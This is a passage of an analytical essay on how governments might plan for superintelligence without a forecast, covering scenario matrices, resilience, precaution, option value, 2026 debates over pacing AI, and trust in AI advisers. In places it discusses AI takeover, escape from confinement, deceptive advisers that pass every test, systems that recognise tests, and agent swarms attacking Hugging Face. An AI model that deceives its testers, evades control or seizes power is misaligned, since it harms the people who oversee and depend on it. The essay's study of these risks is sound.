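In 1998, Vinge liked scenarios partly because they could suggest the "safest strategies" as well as symptoms to watch for. In his scenario without a singularity, an analyst in 2050 blames "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which software's effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of hardware's effectiveness. If so, each thousandfold improvement in hardware would improve software by the same fixed amount, and large projects would keep failing because they were too complex.

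Vinge suggested watching how people built large systems to tell whether this future or a singularity was more likely. If they kept engineering systems to behave in fully specified ways, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to unpredictable, more biological methods, a singularity was more likely, and within ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described in animal terms. Failed software projects would not distinguish the two futures, since he expected some in either case.

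By that test, the evidence has favored a singularity. In 2012, 14 years after Vinge wrote, a neural network won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and developers now train their most capable systems instead of programming their behavior by hand. But Vinge called his suggestion speculation, and the symptom only helps distinguish between the two futures he had in mind. Progress could still stall for a reason unrelated to how people build software.

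Mitchell Porter, another participant in the 1998 exchange, proposed a way to find overlooked scenarios. He suggested collecting all the existing ones and listing the questions on which they differ, such as whether takeoff is sudden. Each question becomes an axis of a matrix, and each cell is a combination of answers. An empty cell is a type of scenario that nobody has developed. Vinge noted that planners often do well to concentrate on three or four scenarios plus a few wild cards, but he found this "spreadsheet" approach attractive for the singularity.

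Each yes-or-no question doubles the number of cells in the matrix. Ten questions give 1,024 cells and twenty give more than a million, so people would need a computer to test plans in all of them. The matrix also can't show that a question is missing. The advisers in the example overlooked the coup because they hadn't asked who might capture the shutdown authority.

Recent exercises on advanced AI have mostly explored a few paths in depth. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises to write *AI 2027*, a story with two endings. The endings diverge when the leading company finds signs that its AI is working against it and has to decide whether to slow down. In one, the company races on and humanity loses control. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control, but a small group ends up with enormous power. Slowing down therefore prevents one disaster but still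 allows another, much as act B does.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2025), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, reports on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players take the roles of governments and AI companies. The facilitators repeatedly saw races between players destabilize the game, and concluded that cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared four strategies for governing AI, from light regulation to an internationally coordinated halt. They assessed each against the risks of loss of control, misuse, war and the lock-in of bad values, and favored building the capacity for a halt.

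Exercises like these can expose a bad assumption, such as a plan that needs rivals to trust each other during a race. They can't show how often the real world would go the same way, because the designers choose the rules and the players know it is a game. As with the story Vinge couldn't write, the superintelligence in the exercise can't be cleverer than the people who decide what it does.

### Resilience

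Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think policymakers should plan without waiting for agreement about where AI is going. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because institutions adopt new technology slowly. Because others expect superintelligence soon, they look for policies that make sense either way. Their main recommendation is *resilience*, which means improving society's ability to cope with harm, including harm nobody has foreseen.

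Narayanan and Kapoor suggest measures that don't require anyone to know which incident will come next, such as early-warning systems, compulsory reporting of AI incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and encouraging software developers to use AI to find security flaws before attackers do. They contrast these measures with attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few trusted organizations, which they think would create single points of failure.

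The main objection is that people can recover from a disaster only if they are still in charge afterwards. A city can rebuild after a flood and learn from its mistakes, but people may not get a second attempt after a superintelligence takes control. The superintelligence might also study the backup systems and disable them first. If 90 per cent of the expected harm from AI comes from events that nobody recovers from, even perfect recovery from everything else removes only 10 per cent of that harm.

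Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that intelligence alone would give an AI system that much power. Their proposals help with recovery, but better security would also make it harder for a superintelligence to break into computers and obtain money, which it would presumably have to do to gain control. It is difficult to say how much harder, since the security would have to hold against an attacker more capable than the people who designed it.

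"AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges that some measures that would increase resilience if AI is a normal technology might make a superintelligence harder to control. One is to release powerful models openly, so that defenders everywhere can use them and no single company dominates. Someone who expects an AI takeover would see this as giving up any chance to recall a dangerous system. Measures like this aren't robust, because planners can't tell whether they will help or harm without the forecast they were trying to avoid.

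A smaller set of measures has support from both sides. In late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a statement of common ground with Kokotajlo and others who had worked on *AI 2027*. Although they expected very different futures, both groups supported transparency and auditing for AI companies, and wanted governments to build the expertise to follow what those companies were doing.

### Precaution

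The *precautionary principle* is a better-known way to act without a forecast. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment states that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This version is fairly weak because it only rejects one excuse for delay. A strong version would forbid any act that might lead to catastrophe unless someone first shows it is safe.

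The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. Building advanced AI might lead to catastrophe, but so might banning it, if the ban left people without a cure for a future plague or drove the research into secret military laboratories. In his view, the principle seems to give an answer only because people overlook some of the dangers.

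In the example at the start of this section, suppose the rule forbids any act that could lead to a result below −5. With the original three scenarios, the rule forbids A and permits B. When the advisers add the attempted coup, the rule forbids B as well, and the government has nothing left to choose.

Philosophers have tried to repair the principle by limiting it. Stephen Gardiner (2006) proposed using maximin as a precautionary rule only when the people choosing have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees, and can't accept some outcomes that the alternatives could lead to. The condition about gains is the hardest to meet for AI, because many people care a great deal about the diseases it might cure. Daniel Steel (2014) added that a precaution must be consistent, meaning that it must itself pass the test used to reject the original act.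 B fails that requirement once the coup is on the list.

Steel's requirement gives planners a reason to look for better options, as RAND researchers did when No Increase failed. The government could change B so that three independent bodies must agree before any shutdown. This would make the authority slower but much harder to capture. Suppose this version is worth 4 in a gradual takeoff, 0 in a sudden one, 1 if progress stalls and −3 in an attempted coup. It isn't the best act in any scenario, but it is the only one that never falls below −5, and a planner using either maximin or minimax regret would choose it.

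## Keeping options open, buying time and deferring to better-informed successors

So far the government has been choosing between plans, but it can also decide when to make the choice. If people will understand superintelligence better in five years, the government may be wise to delay any step it can't reverse, and to leave some questions to people or machines that will know more.

### The value of waiting

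In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed why an irreversible step should pass a stricter test than a reversible one. Suppose a developer clears an ancient forest, and people later realize they valued it more than the buildings that replaced it. Nobody can put the forest back, whereas if the developer leaves it standing, he can still build later if people want the buildings. *Option value* is the extra worth of a choice that leaves later choices open while people learn.

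For example, suppose launching a superintelligence is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, and not launching is worth 0. Launching now has an expected value of

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

If the government waits one period and finds out which case holds, it can launch only in the good case. Later benefits count for a tenth less, so waiting is worth

0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0) = 7.2

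But if the government learns nothing while it waits, it faces the same gamble a period later, worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, so waiting is worse than launching at once, which is worth 4.

If *q* is the probability of finding out in time, waiting is worth 3.6 + 3.6*q*, which exceeds 4 when *q* is greater than one ninth. So even a small chance of learning is enough to justify waiting in this example. But someone who thinks the post-singularity world will stay completely opaque until it arrives has to set *q* to zero.

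Waiting can also help even if nobody learns more about which case holds. If a period of safety research lowers the probability of the bad case from 0.2 to 0.1, waiting is worth 0.9 × (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20) = 6.3.

All of this assumes that nobody else launches while the government waits. Suppose a less careful rival might launch first, with only a 60 per cent chance of the good result. The rival's launch would have an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Even if the government expects to learn everything by waiting, it should wait only if the chance that the rival goes first is below about 35 per cent.

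### The argument over pace in 2026

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that society "may need the option to buy time" and that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for controlling the pace. Zvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that they were asking for a mechanism, not for a slowdown at that point.

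The signatories disagreed about whether anyone should use it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer, a Google employee, thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a planned response to a panicked one. Sam Altman of OpenAI was more favorable. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, quotes him as saying that developers may have to slow down to give society "enough time" to harden itself against new capabilities.

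In September, Anthropic's chief executive asked for a slowdown in AI development (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He thought calls for a pause had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can study how those failures arise and how to prevent them. He believed that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his proposed uses for that time, including more testing and research on what happens inside the models.

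He also thought there was little time left. Within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly behaved as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei's argument therefore relies on both benefits of waiting, that researchers would learn how dangerous the systems are and that they would make them safer. Its weak point is that lessons from today's models may not carry over to a superintelligence, for the same reason that a log of an old system's failures is a poor guide to its replacement. But the bacteria comparison seems fair within limits, since researchers should learn more from a year of work on 2026 models than they would have from a year on 2023 models.

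On 30 November, Amodei (2026) gave figures for part of the proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because he believed that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies could build it safely. He suggested a law that would bar developers from using a much more capable new model to improve later models for its first 60 to 90 days. Anthropic would start with 14 days, as an experiment. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the delay had let it move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

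The next day, Lifland (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* how much delay such measures would cause. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, in force from January 2027 and covering every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day version would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively, and the training delay would add only two or three days. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty. Lifland thought the estimate for the training delay was slightly too low, and it leaves out whatever Anthropic gained by fixing its security. Even so, the measures Amodei had quantified would supply only a small part of the year or two he had asked for.

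Lifland expects that making AI safe will take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without falling behind. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also doubts that careful work and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable.

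Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving at 90 kilometers per hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September he thought Amodei wanted to slow to 50, but after reading about the 14 days he changed this to 85. He says the driver needs to stop. That is right if the fog will lift or somebody can get out and find the edge on foot, but otherwise the driver never gets anywhere. Häggström's advice therefore depends on learning something during the stop, unless the destination isn't worth the risk at all.

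Some lawmakers take roughly that last view. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. In the example above, never launching is worth 0, so a permanent ban beats launching if the chance of disaster is more than one in three. But a ban that lawmakers could lift if the risk fell would be worth more than a permanent one, provided they didn't lift it too early.

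Others reject a slowdown because they expect it would make them lose a race. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes President Trump's reply to the September essay, "whoever wins AI wins". If only the first to finish gets anything, a country gains little by learning more and finishing second. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and protect an American monopoly. Amodei made that reading easier by combining the slowdown with restrictions on chip exports to China. He thinks the restrictions make it safe to slow down because they lower the chance that a rival finishes first.

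Each country therefore has a reason to keep going, even if both would rather stop together. In his 1998 replies, Vinge called a fast takeoff during an arms race "one of the few really deadly developments". He imagined two states that each believe the first to reach superintelligence will win permanently. They spy on each other with ever better technology, until the race comes down to a few final hours in which both take very big risks. He hoped for a slow transition, which he thought would be much safer. By December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, but had not agreed on the pace of AI development.

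### The cost of delay to people now alive

About 170,000 people die every day. A superintelligence that cured most diseases and reversed aging could save many of them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) therefore compares launching one to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He counts only the interests of people who are already alive.

Suppose these people can expect to live another 40 years on average. If they kept the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, they could expect about 1,400. Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone. Launching at once, rather than never, then raises their life expectancy if

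(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent. The threshold is so high because of the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, people should accept a risk of no more than 33 per cent.

The more realistic question is how long to wait. About one person in 40 dies during each year of waiting. With Bostrom's figures, and no discounting of later years, waiting another year when the risk is 20 per cent is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 2 percentage points. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and halves every year, the best time to launch is after about two and a half years, when the risk has fallen to 3.4 per cent. If it falls by only a twentieth each year, the best time to launch is immediately, because more people die from waiting than the safety research saves. Bostrom finds that the best delay is longest when safety improves fairly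 slowly but still fast enough to be worth waiting for.

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have the finished system and can test it directly. In many of the cases he models, the best course is to reach that point quickly, then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. Amodei, by contrast, wants to slow down before systems become that capable. Bostrom's plan works only if developers can study the finished system without letting it do harm. One of the models behind the Hugging Face attack had not been released, which is a reason to place some of the delay earlier.

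In a further version, Bostrom assumes that nobody knows how risky the finished system is. The probability of catastrophe could be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent, each equally likely, so the average is 50 per cent. Developers run a test that the system fails with a probability equal to its risk. One pass lowers the average to about 20 per cent, and one failure raises it to about 80. The best plan then has no fixed launch date. Developers launch soon if the system keeps passing and continue the safety work if it keeps failing. This is option value in its original sense, and Bostrom notes that it disappears if the people in charge won't let the results change their decision. It also shrinks if the system can recognize a test and behave well until it ends.

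People would choose different launch dates. Someone who is 85 or gravely ill has more to gain from an early launch than a healthy 20-year-old, who has time to wait for better odds.

The case for a short delay also depends on leaving out future generations. In an opening note to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had also planned to analyze the timing that minimizes existential risk, and that any overall verdict on timing would have to account for such factors. If trillions of people might live later, even a small reduction in the risk of extinction could justify a long delay. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls the paper's position abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he turns 65.

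### What people can leave to later AI

A government that expects to have much better advice in a few years doesn't need to settle everything now. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, ask which problems people can leave to advanced AI. They think AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years, forcing people to make many consequential, hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession.

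Their test is roughly whether good AI help will arrive before people have to act. People can wait for that help unless the problem arises, or the chance to influence it disappears, first. New weapons of mass destruction may fail the test because AI could help someone build them before it helps anyone defend against them. Autocracy supported by AI may also fail it, since the people seizing power would control the best AI and could keep others from using it. MacAskill and Moorhouse also discuss races to claim resources in space, and whether digital minds deserve moral consideration. Companies might create such minds in large numbers, and come to depend on their labor, before anyone had settled how to treat them.

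The time needed to act matters as much as the date when better advice arrives. Suppose countries will begin claiming resources in space in eight years, a treaty takes five years to negotiate, and trustworthy AI advice is four years away. If negotiators wait for the advice, they will finish a year too late. They could start now and leave the technical details open until the advice arrives. But nobody needs to decide this decade how to govern another galaxy, so people can safely leave that question to successors who know more.

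AI companies plan to use AI to speed up research on making AI safe, and Lifland calls these plans nebulous. Deferring to AI is especially awkward here, because a system has to be fairly trustworthy already before anyone can rely on its advice about how to make AI trustworthy. Developers might get around this by using systems too weak to do much damage, checking their work, and using what they learn to build slightly stronger ones. Each step would have to be small enough for people to check, which is difficult when developers are racing each other.

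### Trusting an adviser nobody can check

The engineer K. Eric Drexler thought that people could confine superhuman machines and examine their results before using them. Vinge considered this impractical. He asked readers to imagine being imprisoned by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. One minute for the masters would be almost two years for the prisoner, who would surely find a way out. Vinge also doubted that people could build rules into such a mind. Rules strict enough to work would make it less capable than unrestricted rivals, so competition would favor the more dangerous, unrestricted minds.

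An adviser could do harm without escaping if people followed its bad advice. A good record doesn't fully settle whether to trust it. Suppose people think there is a 10 per cent chance that the adviser is deceptive, and that an honest or a deceptive adviser would be certain to pass every test they give it. After a thousand passed tests, the probability of deception is still 10 per cent. Only a test that a deceptive adviser might fail can change it. This is harder than approving a successor whose design people can inspect, because they may have only the adviser's answers to judge it by.

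Some answers, such as formal proofs, are easier to check than to find. For questions without proofs, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. They hoped that exposing a lie would be easier than defending one. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Akbir Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Human judges answered 88 per cent correctly after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without one.

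That is a large improvement, but the judges could have understood the stories if they had read them, and the debaters could quote passages that the judges knew to be genuine. Nobody has shown that debate works when the judge cannot understand the evidence, or when both debaters gain from the same false answer.

People can still limit the damage from a mistake. They can ask the adviser for several plans and choose one they can reverse, or ask for an experiment that would expose a bad plan early. A cure for one disease, tested on a few volunteers first, requires much less trust than a new constitution for the world.

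### The long reflection

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on existential risk, argues that humanity should first reduce the risk of its own destruction to a low level. It should then take time, perhaps centuries, to work out what kind of future would be best before doing anything irreversible with its future. He calls this period of deferral the *long reflection*. Ordinary life would go on during it, and many people would take little part.

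Such a delay would sacrifice very little of what humanity might achieve. Ord estimates that the expansion of the universe puts about one part in five billion of the reachable galaxies beyond our reach each year, so a thousand years of reflection would lose one part in five million. The loss to people now alive that Bostrom describes is much larger, but only if medical progress also has to wait, which Ord's proposal does not require.

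Hanson objected in 2021 that somebody would have to stop everyone else from taking irreversible steps throughout the reflection. He expected this to require a powerful world government, which might never let the reflection end. If so, creating the government would itself be an irreversible step, taken before the reflection that was supposed to come first. Other critics doubt that even a long reflection would lead people to agree, or suspect that the result would depend on who took part.

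Countries have managed narrower versions without a world government. In the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, twelve countries agreed to freeze territorial claims without settling who was right, and the freeze still holds. But nobody expected Antarctica to decide the balance of military power, so no country gave up much by waiting. The treaty also allows scientific research to continue, whereas some people want to stop research on superintelligence.

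Ord's critics may be right that nobody can arrange centuries of reflection. A shorter period could still be useful, such as a twenty-year agreement not to give any AI system permanent authority. Governments could enforce that more easily than a ban on everything irreversible, and an expiry date would make the restriction less likely to become permanent.

### Making people better able to understand

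If machines are going to be too intelligent for people to follow, another response is to make people more intelligent. Vinge turned to this idea in 1993, immediately after admitting that it might not be clear which early nudge was the right one. He called it *intelligence amplification* and counted every improvement in people's ability to find and share information as a form of it. He thought a person with a doctorate and a good computer workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

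He proposed projects that ordinary computer science departments could start on. Departments could enter teams of people and computers in chess tournaments, or build networks that made a group more effective than its members working separately. Decision-makers could use software that took guidance from them as well as giving them answers. He also considered direct connections to the brain. Even a link carrying 100 bits per second would help stroke patients who otherwise had to pick words from menus.

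Chess players tried his suggestion. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines. They beat teams that included grandmasters, largely because they were better at working with their programs. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing to their play. Amplification gave people a useful role for a while, but didn't keep them level with machines that continued to improve. It might work better for helping people understand what machines have found, as grandmasters seem to have done by studying AlphaZero's moves.

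Vinge had hoped that his discussion would reveal clearly safer routes to the singularity, but he was sure only that the proposals deserved consideration and "may give us more options". Some of them frightened him. Amplifying individuals' intelligence would create a "rather sinister elite", and evolution has led people to treat competition as deadly. A machine built from scratch might be kinder than an amplified human.

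Another drawback of amplification, more obvious now than in 1993, is that it helps the people who build AI as well as the people who try to understand it. If AI doubles the speed of both safety research and capability research, safety researchers do the same amount of work as before by the time a dangerous system arrives, but they have half as many months to change course. They get more done before then only if the tools speed up their work more than capability research, or if companies assign more of the amplified labor to safety.

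### Whether early choices last

Vinge's advice to set good initial conditions is useful only if those conditions still matter later. A simple game shows how they might. An urn contains one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same color, and repeats this many times. The share of red balls gradually settles at a value that can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

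If the first ball is red, the expected final share of red rises from one half to two thirds. If the urn has already grown to 50 red and 50 blue, drawing a red ball raises the expected share only to 51/101, or about 50.5 per cent. The first draw therefore shifts the expected share more than thirty times as much as the later one, although the two draws look the same to an observer.

Other processes end up in the same state however they began. A room with a thermostat reaches the same temperature by the afternoon whether the morning was warm or cold.

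History will be more like the urn if a single superintelligence keeps the goals its makers gave it, and more like the thermostat if competition decides which values prevail. Nobody knows which is more likely, and the answer may differ between choices. In a thousand years, the date of the first superintelligence might hardly matter, while who controlled it might matter a great deal.

Some early choices have had lasting effects. In 1787, the framers of the United States Constitution gave every state an equal vote in the Senate and made that rule almost impossible to amend. Each state still has two senators, even though California, which the framers could not have foreseen, now has more than 60 times as many people as Wyoming. Other examples are less certain. The economist Paul David argued in 1985 that people still use the QWERTY keyboard because of accidents in the early typewriter market,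 but Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the evidence for a better layout was weak. If QWERTY is about as good as its rivals, its survival doesn't show that an early accident locked people into a bad choice.

Vinge's avalanche is a better comparison for the timing of the singularity than for its direction. A skier can start an avalanche, but the shape of the mountain determines where the snow goes. People protect a village by building barriers on the slope beforehand. For AI, the equivalent would be laws, security and habits of oversight already in place when progress became very fast.

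A mistaken early choice can do more harm the longer it lasts, so someone who shares Vinge's doubt about the right nudge has a reason to prefer choices that later people can revise. A constitution for a world with superintelligence could fix how people change the rules and leave most of the rules open. Even such a constitution would favor some futures over others, because whoever wrote the amendment procedure would decide whose agreement counted.
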